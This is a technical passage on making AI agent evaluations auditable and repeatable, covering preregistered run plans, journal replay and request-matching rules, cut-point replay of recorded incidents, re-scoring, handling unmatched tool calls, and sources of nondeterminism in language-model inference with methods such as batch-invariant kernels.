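A seal preserves errors along with everything else. During *Pollard*'s first study with hosted models, a process kept running after the terminal that started it was interrupted. The developers then signed the next study's plan, which understated how much money they had already spent. The signature was valid even though the figure was wrong. They discovered the error through a separate spending monitor, stopped the study, and counted the unsettled calls at the highest amount they could have cost. Similarly, if a faulty lookup tool reports that the kettle cost 400 dollars, the journal will preserve the wrong price.

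Hashing also can't reveal a call that bypassed the recorder. Finding such a call requires an outside source, such as the tool server's own log or the model provider's bill.

The hardest problem to detect is selective reporting. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one pass in $k$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An agent that handles the refund correctly only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. The experimenter can publish only a passing run, with a complete journal, a valid signature and an entry in a public log, and every check will succeed even though readers cannot tell that there were nine other runs.

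Registering the runs beforehand makes such omissions visible. Before the first run, the experimenter publishes a plan, or at least a timestamped digest of one, that fixes:

- the tasks, the agent's version and the contract snapshot
- the number of runs and an identifier for each
- the main measure and how to calculate it
- how to count crashes, timeouts and exhausted budgets
- the conditions for stopping early or repeating a run

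If the plan lists ten refund runs and the experimenter publishes one, readers can ask for the other nine. A strict rule would count any missing run as a failure.

The rule for scoring crashed runs can greatly change a result. Pollard's first hosted study had 162 runs, half with Pollard and half without. Only 34 finished, and the other 128 ended in errors, mostly because the software and the providers' services were incompatible. The developers had decided in advance to score such runs as zero, which gave a success rate of 13% (21 of 162). Dropping the errors afterwards would have raised it to 62% (21 of 34). Their plan also prohibited shrinking the follow-up study after seeing results. When they couldn't afford all of it, they reported the ten pairs of runs they had completed and did not claim that these showed equal performance.

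Evaluations also need a rule for handling trial runs. Chen and colleagues fixed their test procedures and source-code digests before the formal runs, and used different random seeds for the trials. They also reported five batches of trials that they had to interrupt, including one that completed none of its 12 planned runs.

An experimenter can still get around registration by testing an agent privately, choosing the tasks it does well on and then registering a study of those tasks. Pollard's developers acknowledge that signed plans don't remove bias in the choice of tasks or replace an independent reproduction. An experimenter could also register several studies and publish only the best, unless the register is public and someone compares it with the published results. Another check is to compare the plan with the model provider's usage records. If the plan lists ten runs of three model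 calls each, and the provider billed the project for 300 calls, the experimenter needs to explain the other 270.

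## Replaying the recorded run

A colleague who has checked the refund run's manifest can now replay the run. The replay software stands in for the model, the order database and the payment service, and answers each request with the response recorded in the journal.

### The replay algorithm

1. Restore the starting state from the snapshot, including the saved time and the positions of the random streams.
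2. Start the program and contract versions that the manifest names.
3. Intercept each request at a boundary before it leaves the program.
4. Look for the matching request in the journal.
5. If there is one, return its recorded outcome and mark that outcome as used.
6. If there isn't, log a divergence, then either stop or continue under a rule chosen beforehand.
7. When the program ends, check that it used every recorded outcome and that the final state has the recorded digest.

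In the twelve-entry journal, the program's first prompt matches entry 2, so the software returns entry 3, the model's request to look up order 1182. The lookup matches entry 4, and the program receives the order record from entry 5. When the program requests the 40-dollar refund, the software returns the old confirmation from entry 9 without transferring any money.

Recorded outcomes include errors. If the payment service timed out in the original run, the replay has to produce the same timeout, because the program may respond by retrying. NovaFabric repeats recorded errors from model providers, but Chronicle can't yet repeat an error at a boundary it serves from the record.

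Step 7 catches a program that does too little. Suppose a programmer changes the code so that it stops right after the payment. Every request it makes still matches the recording, so the only sign of the change is the unused closing message. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, NovaFabric treats an unused response as a divergence, and by default any divergence makes the replay fail. NovaFabric returns a different error code if the software environment doesn't match the recorded one, so an automated test can distinguish a changed agent from a faulty setup.

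### Matching a request to the record

Step 4 needs a rule for matching each new request to a recorded one. Matching by *position* gives the nth request the nth recorded outcome. Matching by *name and count* gives the third order lookup, for example, the outcome of the third recorded order lookup. Matching by *digest* hashes the request and returns the outcome stored under that hash.

Suppose a longer refund run looks up the order, reads the returns policy, checks the customer's identity, pays the refund and looks up the order again. The table shows how each rule, used alone, handles five cases.

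| What the program does | Position | Name and count | Digest of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy before the order | Returns the order record as the policy | Returns the right results | Returns the right results |
| First looks up order 1183 instead of 1182 | Returns the kettle's record | Returns the kettle's record | Stops |
| Pays before checking identity | Returns the identity result as the payment confirmation | Doesn't notice | Doesn't notice |
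| Adds a third lookup of order 1182 at the end | Stops, because the record has run out | Stops | Returns a stored record |
| Looks up order 1182 before and after the refund, as recorded | Returns the right results | Returns the right results | May return the same record twice |

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, matches calls by their arguments and the simulated state of the session rather than by position, because an agent may harmlessly swap two reads. Including the state also handles the last case in the table, since the order's status changes once the refund goes through.

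Chronicle matches by name and count. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this misses any reordering that leaves each count the same, such as paying before the identity check. They suggest adding a digest of the order of the recorded crossings, but the version they tested doesn't have one.

ActiveGraph matches calls by digest. The digest of a model call covers the system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. The digest of a tool call covers the tool's name and arguments. A digest can reveal a change only in the fields it covers, though it can indirectly reveal that tool results arrived in a different order if the next model request lists them in order of arrival.

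The tool in *Repair or Resample?* requires each request to match the recorded one in both position and content. This rule lets few errors through, but it also stops the replay over harmless changes, such as a new request identifier. The recorder can remove known identifiers before comparing requests, but if it removes too much, the rule will accept requests that differ in substance.

### How much of the run happens again

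A full replay runs only the code between boundaries, which is enough to test a changed parser or stopping rule. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which checks the evidence behind evaluations of buying and selling agents, starts from a model's recorded raw text and repeats the parsing, rule enforcement, buyer's choice and scoring. For sellers that follow a fixed script, it starts earlier and regenerates the offers.

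ActiveGraph has two replay modes. In *strict* mode, it reruns the program's code, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. In *permissive* mode, the default when someone loads a run, requests that match the record get the stored response, while the rest go to the live model or tool and produce new events. If a programmer rewords the refund agent's instructions, strict replay stops at the first prompt, while permissive replay sends that prompt to the model, so the result is partly a replay and partly a new run.

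Nakajima demonstrated ActiveGraph on the task of researching three companies. Some code reacts to each company by generating questions, and other code searches a set of documents for answers, extracts claims, identifies risks and writes a memo. The run produced 24 questions, 25 claims with evidence, one contradiction, three risks and three memos. A second run produced an identical journal of 671 events.

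Both runs read all model and tool responses from stored files, so the demonstration works offline and finishes in under 30 seconds. The identical journals show that ActiveGraph behaves consistently when it receives the same responses, but not that a live model would generate the same 24 questions again.

NovaFabric has five modes, and only two of them run the program.

| Mode | Runs the program? | What it does |
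|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | Displays the record |
| Semantic | No | Scores how similar the wording of the recorded responses is |
| Exact | No | Checks whether every call has a random seed and the record describes a deterministic software environment |
| Mocked | Yes | Supplies model and tool results from the record |
| Intervention | Yes | Replaces chosen results to test a "what if" question |

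Some of these names are misleading. "Exact" replay reports whether a run is eligible for exact repetition but doesn't repeat it, and "semantic" replay compares text without assessing its meaning. The intervention mode is experimental, and it writes replaced tool results to the output record but never passes them to the program. Changing the kettle's price to 400 dollars would therefore edit the record without showing how the agent would have reacted.

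Mocked replay can also include live calls if the user allows them. NovaFabric requires separate permission for tools that only read, tools that write, tools with external effects and tools with unknown effects. In permissive mode, a model call of a type that NovaFabric can't replay goes to the real provider. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so anyone who needs an offline replay should disconnect the machine.

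### What a passed strict replay proves

A passed strict replay proves that this version of the program, given the same starting state and recorded results, produced the same events as the original run. If a programmer has reorganised the refund code since then, the replay shows that the changes did not affect the recorded events in this case, but they could still affect a run where the customer gives no order number.

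In the later paper, Nakajima sets three conditions for this kind of replay. Every result the program needs must be in the record or follow deterministically from it, no request may have an unknown outcome, and the replay must make no live calls. Even then, a passing result applies only to the recorded execution order.

A strict replay can pass even when the program reads something the recorder missed. Suppose the refund program reads the machine's clock to check the 30-day return period. A replay on the tenth day produces the same events as the original, because the kettle is still eligible. On the thirty-first day, the program rejects the refund and the replay fails. Replaying with the clock set to several dates would expose the problem sooner.

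*Proof of Execution* (2026), which presents a system for verifying agents' actions, states the assumptions formally. Its theorem guarantees that a replay produces the same final result and lasting changes if the record is well formed and passes verification, the program is deterministic and no hidden input affects it. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that are neither deterministic nor saved. The theorem also applies only to the recorded context, so it doesn't imply that the outside world still resembles the recorded one.

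The same issue affects agrepl, a tool that records an agent's network traffic through a proxy. Taiwrash, in *agrepl*, describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", but the tool runs the original command again, without outside network access, and looks up only the responses. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, defines a function that matches requests to the record, and also proves that agrepl's replay is deterministic.

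Such a proof applies to a real agent only if anything the proxy can't record, such as clock readings and local files, stays fixed in some other way, along with the order in which parallel code runs. The matching function also has to pick the right response when the program sends the same request twice.

Mudasiru tested agrepl with 250 replays across five workloads. Replay fidelity was 1.0, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%. The fidelity result is good evidence that agrepl can repeat those workloads reliably, but weaker evidence about other agents, which might use local randomness or send requests in a different order.

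A strict replay may fail just because software displays a result differently, as with many of the mismatches Liu and Lu found in AppWorld, so it's worth checking the final state before discarding the recording.

### Testing a fix with cut-point replay

A full replay can't test a change to a tool, because it returns the tool's recorded result without running the tool. *Cut-point replay* solves this by running chosen crossings live and supplying the others from the record. Chawla and Koul built Chronicle to do this and tested it on six recorded incidents they had constructed, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call.

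| Incident | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The tool used the order number as the amount | A cap on refunds |
| Invoice | The invoice went out in the wrong currency | A currency check |
| Trade | The tool read a dollar amount as a number of shares | A cap on the trade's value |
| Email | The message went to too many people | A list of permitted recipients |
| Payout | Someone substituted another account | An account check |
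| Deletion | The tool deleted a production file | A check before deletion |

In the trade incident, a request for about $1,000 led the tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The cut-point test replays the model's first recorded answer, so the tool receives the same arguments as before. The tool and the second model call then run live, and the test checks whether the tool blocks the sale. For all six incidents, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the fixed code and a version with harmless changes. It also tolerated 30 unrelated rewordings.

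Chawla and Koul compared this method with a baseline that supplied every result from the record. The baseline failed all three versions of the code because it always returned the recorded unsafe result. Since the researchers wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, the comparison confirms that the method works as designed but doesn't measure how many faults the method would find in other software.

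They then made 192 small changes, called *mutants*, to the code of the fixed tools, for example by changing a constant or replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". A test catches a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the original fix. Cut-point tests caught 51 mutants and the baseline caught none.

These recordings could not catch 110 of the 141 surviving mutants. Those mutants either altered code that the recorded input never reached or altered a check without changing its decision on that input. Suppose the faulty refund tool tries to pay 1,182 dollars for order 1182 and the fix caps refunds at 100 dollars. A mutant that raises the cap to 101 dollars still blocks the payment, so only a second recording with a refund of 101 dollars could catch it.

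The other 31 survivors changed details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. Excluding the 110 mutants that no test could catch, the cut-point tests caught 51 of 82, or 62%. No surviving mutant let the recorded unsafe action through.

Chronicle's full replays had no divergences in 20 repetitions. To check whether its 23 microseconds of overhead per crossing matter in practice, Chawla and Koul timed 100 calls to a small model on a laptop, half of them with recording on. The calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within the normal variation between calls.

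The simulated models gave fixed answers, so even the live model call in a cut-point test was predictable. A real model's answer could vary, and the test could pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The incidents also had no loops, retries or parallel calls, which are harder to match. Chronicle doesn't undo the effects of tools that run live, so the experimenter needs to run destructive ones in a sandbox.

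### Applying a new grader

Re-scoring a run doesn't require replaying it if the grader reads only the saved conversation or final state. If the grader needs a working environment, the software must first rebuild one by replaying the agent's actions, and any error in that replay can change the score.

This happened to the four τ²-bench files whose environments lacked the simulated customer's tools. Liu traced the fault to a check that matched one agent's name but not a closely related agent's. Every replayed call to the missing tools returned "not found", but a recent release had made replay more lenient, so the command printed warnings and continued. A strict replay would have stopped at the first missing tool.

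Re-scoring can also change results without any such fault. Applying new criteria to four older files of τ²-bench airline tasks changed the verdict on 77 of 800 runs, some from pass to fail and others the reverse. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks. Re-scoring with the old grader first helps, because if it doesn't reproduce the old scores, the fault is in the replay or the grading software, not the new criteria.

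The new grader may need data that nobody saved. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a paper on creating benchmarks automatically, couldn't re-score its earlier coding runs because it hadn't stored the agents' code changes. Its developers had to run models again on 56 new tasks, with a newer model at the top of the range, so the results came from a new experiment. It also found that replacing a language-model grader with one from another model family raised scores by about 11.5 points but didn't change the agents' ranking. A pass mark set with one grader therefore doesn't carry over to another.

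A fuller record allows a more detailed grade. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from logs of monitoring data, reproduced its scores by replaying saved runs. It also compared the final answers from 216 failed runs with the source data and tool records. The final answer had passed its own check in 123 of these runs. In 202 of the 216, the comparison found at least one failure that the final-answer check had missed.

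UK AISI's *inspect score* warns against using Inspect's re-scoring command on logs from untrusted sources, because the command runs code named in the log. Re-scoring with a language-model grader also makes live model calls, unless the experimenter records and replays them.

### When the agent asks something new

If an experimenter replaces the refund agent's model, the new model may search by customer, a request for which the journal has no recorded result. Khatchadourian therefore requires an explicit rule for such unmatched calls.

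*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids unmatched calls by giving a new model the recorded tool results whether or not it would have requested them. The software then compares the two models' observations, inferences and final verdicts. This can test whether the new model would still approve the refund after reading the same order record, but not whether it would have found the record itself.

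If the new agent chooses its own calls, an experimenter can refuse those without a match in the recording, send them to the live service or simulate a response. Each option affects the results differently.

| Policy | In the refund run | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The search by customer returns an error | Penalises agents that take valid but unrecorded paths |
| Call live | The search returns today's orders | Mixes old and new data, and may cause new external effects |
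| Simulate | A model invents a plausible list of orders | Rewards or penalises agents for the simulator's mistakes |

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, measured how often these situations arise. They recorded calls to 993 real tools and used the recordings to train and test a small model. If a request had no exact match, a language model compared it with similar recorded calls and decided how to respond. In 16 evaluations of the model at different stages of training, the agent made 124,765 tool calls:

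| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Exact match, recorded response | 33.1% |
| Different wording but the same meaning, recorded response | 18.4% |
| Small difference, newly written response | 13.8% |
| Different meaning, error | 34.7% |

Only about half of the calls therefore received a real recorded response. A plural search term could count as having the same meaning, but a request for a different file format got a newly written response.

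Lu and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors rarely blocked valid approaches. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed greatly from the recorded ones. In successful runs, about 24% of calls departed from the recorded solution, so the simulator did allow some alternatives. But refusing a valid call can itself make a run fail, so sorting calls by the run's outcome can't separate valid refused calls from mistaken ones. Sending a sample of the refused calls to the real tools would help show how many were valid.

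Another complication is that a model trained on recordings can learn which requests the simulator accepts. Training raised the score of Lu and colleagues' model from 28.1% to 41.5% on their own test, almost equal to the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which hadn't trained in the simulator. Some of the improvement carried over to real tools, including a rise from 40% to 60% on a set of file tasks, so the model learned more than what the simulator accepts.

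*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan trips for groups, simulates every unmatched call. The software gives a language model the eight most similar recorded calls as examples, and the model invents a response. The software saves this response in a separate file, so the main record contains only real ones, and researchers can later send the missed requests to the real service. But the new responses would come from a later date, so a hotel price from June might appear beside a flight price from October.

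Simulation can also make the task too easy. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark that simulates entire services, leaves out the outages, usage limits and connection failures of real ones. An agent that can't recover from a failed payment could score as well there as one that can. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* warns that a simulator and a grader may share blind spots, and recommends confirming any improvement with a limited release to real users.

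Live calls avoid invented data, but their results can contradict the recording. For example, if a shop has paid a refund since the run was recorded, an agent that looks up the order in the recording and then checks the live payment service will find the refund pending in one and paid in the other. Agents that make more calls with no match in the recording also see more live data, so two agents in the same comparison may face different tasks.

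The experimenter can limit the damage by fixing the policy in the contract snapshot and reporting how many runs contained an unmatched call. If $n$ is the number of runs, $s$ the number that passed using only recorded results, and $u$ the number with an unmatched call, the share that would have passed in the original environment lies between

$$\frac{s}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+u}{n}.$$

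The lower figure is the pass rate if every run with an unmatched call would have failed, and the upper figure is the rate if they would all have passed. Suppose agent A passes seven of ten runs, fails two and makes an unmatched call in one, so its range is 70–80%. Agent B passes four, fails one and makes unmatched calls in five, so its range is 40–90%. If the software refuses unmatched calls and counts those runs as failures, A appears to win by 70% to 40%, although B may be the better agent. To find out which is better, the experimenter has to give both agents a working copy of the order database.

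## Dealing with randomness in the model

A working copy of the order database can handle any query from a new agent, but the model can still produce different outputs for identical calls. An experimenter can record those outputs, make the computation repeatable, or sample the model many times.

| Treatment | In the refund run | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Record the output | Replay returns the stored request to refund 40 dollars | The model gave this answer in this run |
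| Control the computation | The same model, given the same prompt, requests the same refund again | This model and setup produce this answer, and anyone with the same setup can check it |
| Sample many times | The agent attempts the task 100 times and succeeds in 70 | The agent succeeds about 70% of the time under these conditions |

Replays use the model's recorded answers, and reruns sample new ones. Controlling the model's computation lets a colleague regenerate an answer and check that the named model produces the recorded text. The journal alone isn't enough to establish this. Control also makes it possible to isolate the effect of an instruction after a fork. If two continuations start from the same state, their tools behave identically and only one instruction differs, that instruction must have caused any difference in the outcome.

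### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same text

At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token. The software normally turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. At temperature zero, it takes the token with the highest score instead. At higher temperatures, setting a seed makes the draw use the same random numbers each time. Neither setting keeps the scores the same, and they can change slightly when the same model processes the same prompt again.

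They change because computers round. A floating-point number keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum affects its result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

On the left, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a far larger number. On the right, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. A model's scores come from a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms.

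In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced randomness in a model's output mainly to the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together. The batch size affects the order in which graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers. The paper showed that a common explanation, that GPUs do many calculations in parallel and add the results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

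*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. The sum is computed by a *kernel*, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. If a request arrives alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If four requests arrive together, each processor handles whole requests and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. With the numbers $10^{20}$, 0, $-10^{20}$ and 0.1, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 0.1.

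Real differences are much smaller, but they matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) examines an answer in which a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. Every later token then depended on a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's answers vary at temperature zero by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

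In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs shared almost no further stretches of text.

Factors other than batch size can change a model's answers. On one type of GPU, Qi and colleagues got different answers to the same prompt even when the server processed it alone. They traced the differences to one library's attention kernel, and the answers became identical when they turned that kernel off.

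These small differences add up over an agent's run. If each call repeats with probability $q$, given that everything before it has repeated, a run of $n$ calls repeats with probability $q^n$. For 40 calls at 0.98,

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

So the whole run repeats only about 45% of the time. For it to repeat 95% of the time, each call would have to repeat about 99.87% of the time. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch shape altered the model's function call in two of 188 test queries. At that rate, a 40-call run would make the same function calls about 65% of the time.

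### Making the computation repeat

*Batch-invariant kernels* add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in the model that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention was the hardest, because servers speed it up by dividing a long text among processors. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 items into four groups of 250 but use a different number of groups when the server is busier. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, leaving 232 items in the last group, so the order of addition doesn't depend on the load.

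With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach. vLLM, the program that Thinking Machines Lab used, now has a batch-invariant mode too.

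*Verified speculation*, the method in LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their mistakes:

1. The server generates several tokens in the ordinary way.
2. It processes those tokens again in a batch of fixed shape, which always adds in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the model's stored intermediate values with those from the check, so that small errors can't affect later tokens.

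LLM-42 lets a user request repeatable answers for some calls and not others. When one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without any checks and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode.

Studies disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every call must be repeatable, as evaluations usually require. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one such test, and it recomputed at most 11% of tokens. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed checking. In their tests, LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens generated by an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% of those generated by a mixture-of-experts model, where a rounding difference can change which parts of the model process a token. Anyone choosing LLM-42 for an evaluation should therefore time it on the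 model they plan to test.

CoRun uses *padding* to give the kernels the same batch shape every time. The server processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. Most kernels compute the same result for a request wherever it is in a batch of fixed size, so CoRun replaces or restricts only the exceptions. It also assigns random numbers by request rather than by place in the batch, so seeded sampling is repeatable at temperatures above zero.

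Zhao and colleagues tested 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32. All the answers matched, but none was longer than eight tokens. The Feynman answers matched for 102 tokens without any special kernels, so matching text this short would be weak evidence on its own. The probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly at every step, which is stronger evidence.

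CoRun processed 15–324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. It works best when the server is full. With only one active request, it was slower than them once the batch had more than 64 slots.

*Fixed batch geometry*, used in BlockLock, sorts prompts into length classes and gives each one a row of fixed width, so the other requests in a batch can change without altering the shape of the calculation. Qi and colleagues ran each test request ten times alongside different requests, using five models and three types of GPU. The text matched in 52.59% of pairs of runs with ordinary batching and in all pairs with BlockLock.

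The extra time BlockLock takes depends on how well the prompts fit their rows. In batches of four, it added about 5–7% to vLLM's running time on average, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled the running time. On one group of code-editing requests, BlockLock took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching. It took less than a third as long as a version of CoRun, but that comparison used batches of four, which leave most of CoRun's places empty.

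| Method | Evidence that answers repeat | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | 1,000 of 1,000 long answers identical | 42–55 seconds instead of 26 |
| LLM-42 | Follows from the check, if the check itself repeats | 2% fewer tokens per second with one protected request in 11; disputed when every request needs protection |
| CoRun | 96 of 96 short answers identical, with exactly matching probabilities | 32.6 milliseconds per generation step instead of 19.4 |
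| BlockLock | All pairs identical, against 52.59% with ordinary batching | About 5–7% more time in vLLM, and up to 43.5% in one PyTorch test |

The overhead figures come from different models and workloads, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. For most evaluations, the batch-invariant mode in vLLM or SGLang is a sensible starting point because it keeps outputs the same when the batch size changes. The faster methods are worth the extra setup for large evaluations run many times on the same machines.

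### What still varies across hardware and kernels

None of these methods guarantees the same text on a different type of GPU. Zhao and colleagues also exclude changes in kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share the model. BlockLock requires the same batch size and length classes as well.

*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) shows that the choice of kernel can change a model's output. Many servers store a model's weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, and vLLM uses one of two kernels to multiply them. Each kernel gives the same output every time, but the two kernels' outputs differed on all eight test prompts. The integer sums are exact, so the difference comes from the last step, which multiplies the sums by scaling factors and rounds the result.

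Chen rebuilt the models with scaling factors that are powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a floating-point number's exponent, so it normally needs no rounding. The two kernels then gave identical answers to all eight prompts at each of three model sizes. The models' average errors in predicting text changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. The rebuilt models are new models and behave slightly differently, so an experimenter must choose the scaling before the evaluation and record the new weights' digest.

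For a model on the experimenter's own machines, the manifest should name the type and number of GPUs, the serving software, the kernels, the number format and the batch settings. A short test can confirm the setup by sending the same long prompt to the server when it is idle and when it is busy, then comparing the token probabilities as well as the text.

### Limits of hosted models

With a hosted model, the provider controls the hardware, kernels and batch size, so the experimenter can't use any of these methods. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which every hosted model tested gave varying results under supposedly deterministic settings. The gap between the best and worst scores obtainable from the repeated runs reached 70%.

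A seed is worth recording where the provider accepts one, but Khatchadourian warns that it doesn't guarantee exact repetition on either a remote service or a local machine. Settings may also fail to reach the provider. In Khatchadourian's older experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Claude models, but the requests omitted it.

Version names vary in precision. In those experiments, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" included a date but "gemini-2.0-flash" didn't. In the 2026 experiments for Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench*, the providers returned the model names that the program had requested. This rules out a declared substitution, but Khatchadourian couldn't verify which weights produced each response. It was also unclear whether the provider had reused cached results, which could make repeated runs agree more often than independent ones.

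Before the evaluation, the experimenter should check the provider's current documentation for:

- whether the model accepts a seed and a temperature, and what the provider promises about repetition
- whether the name refers to a fixed version or can move to a newer one
- when the provider plans to retire the model

A dated copy of those pages belongs with the contract snapshot, since the provider may change them later. Reruns and forks have to happen before the provider retires the model, because only the journal remains after that. To detect unannounced changes, an experimenter can run a small set of tasks many times at the start and end of the study and compare the success rates. A few changed answers would not be enough evidence, because a hosted model's answers vary anyway.

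### How often agents agree with themselves

Khatchadourian tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the data-quality cases as part of a larger experiment in *Replayable Financial Agents*, which also covered other models and alerts about suspicious transactions. The table shows the percentage of cases on which every run gave the same decision, and the percentage on which every run called the same tools in the same order. The first two models ran locally at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

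| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: decision | Alerts: tool order | Data problems: decision | Data problems: tool order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 92 | 84 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 66 | 94 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 44 | 84 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 44 | 64 | 20 |

GPT-OSS varied on both the alerts and the data problems despite its fixed settings. Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools every time on all 50 alerts, varying only the order of its tool calls and how often it repeated them. On the data problems, its set of tools changed in 44% of cases.

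The number of runs also affects these percentages. If each run independently gives one decision with 90% probability and another with 10%, three runs all agree with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 73\%$, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. Qwen's results over eight runs are therefore more impressive than the same percentages over three would be.

*DFAH-Bench* uses a more lenient measure. A case in which two out of three runs agree scores 67%, but would count as a failure if every run had to match. Sonnet 4's 84% on data problems would be about 95% on the lenient measure if all its disagreements were two against one. The 94–95% agreement in *DFAH-Bench* therefore doesn't show that the newer models were more consistent.

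Even when all three decisions matched, the newer models' tool calls, including their inputs and results, differed in about two-thirds of cases. Behaviour was much more stable on a more rigid task, in which two small local models had to call the same four tools in every case. Both models repeated their calls, decisions and final text exactly in all eight runs of every case that Khatchadourian could score.

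### Agreement is not correctness

An agent can make the same mistake in every run. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a rule required the agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more between two financial records. In all three runs, IBM's small model Granite 4.1 found a difference of 2,000 cents but chose to investigate instead of escalating.

A larger test compared two models that decided whether a banking agent could take an action. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations with known correct decisions and asked each model about each situation three times. One model wrote out its decision, while the other returned a category with probabilities.

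| | Written decision | Category with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement among three answers | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Answers that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with three wrong answers | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |

The more consistent model was much less accurate, so choosing a model by agreement alone would have favoured the wrong one. Perfect agreement can also mean that there was nothing to compare, as in the earlier study, where a text-only model scored 100% for repeating its tool calls because it made none.

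### One repeatable run is still one draw

Suppose the refund agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the experimenter installs batch-invariant kernels and sets the seed to 42. If that seed leads to the mug refund, the agent will refund the mug every time. A hundred repetitions will confirm that the result is repeatable, but they give no more information about the success rate than a single run.

To measure the rate, the experimenter has to use different seeds, for example 1 to 100, and choose them before seeing any results. Each run is then repeatable, and the runs together form a sample. An experimenter comparing two agents can also give both the same random numbers to reduce noise in the comparison.

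At temperature zero, changing the seed has no effect. An experimenter can use it if the agent will run that way in practice, but the score doesn't describe the same agent at temperature 0.7. The score also applies only to the exact wording tested. In another test of the two banking models, Khatchadourian renamed the identifiers of tool calls and changed the formatting of the data without changing its content. Relative to ordinary repetition, this changed the category model's decisions an estimated 10 percentage points more than the other model's. Testing the refund agent with several wordings of the customer's message would show whether it is similarly sensitive.

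### Choosing and reporting the number of runs

The right number of runs depends on how precise the answer has to be. If the refund agent succeeds in seven runs out of ten, a standard 95% interval for its success rate, the Wilson interval, runs from 40% to 89%. With 70 successes in 100 runs, it runs from 60% to 78%. For a success rate near $p$ and a margin of $w$ on either side, the approximate number of independent runs is

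$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{w^2}.$$

At $p = 0.7$, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 81 runs, and a margin of five requires about 323. Rare failures require a separate calculation. To be 95% confident that the agent refunds the wrong item in less than 1% of runs, an experimenter needs 299 runs with no wrong refunds.

Most evaluations have many tasks, so the experimenter must decide whether to add tasks or repeat existing ones. With $T$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the standard error of the average success rate is

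$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Tk}}.$$

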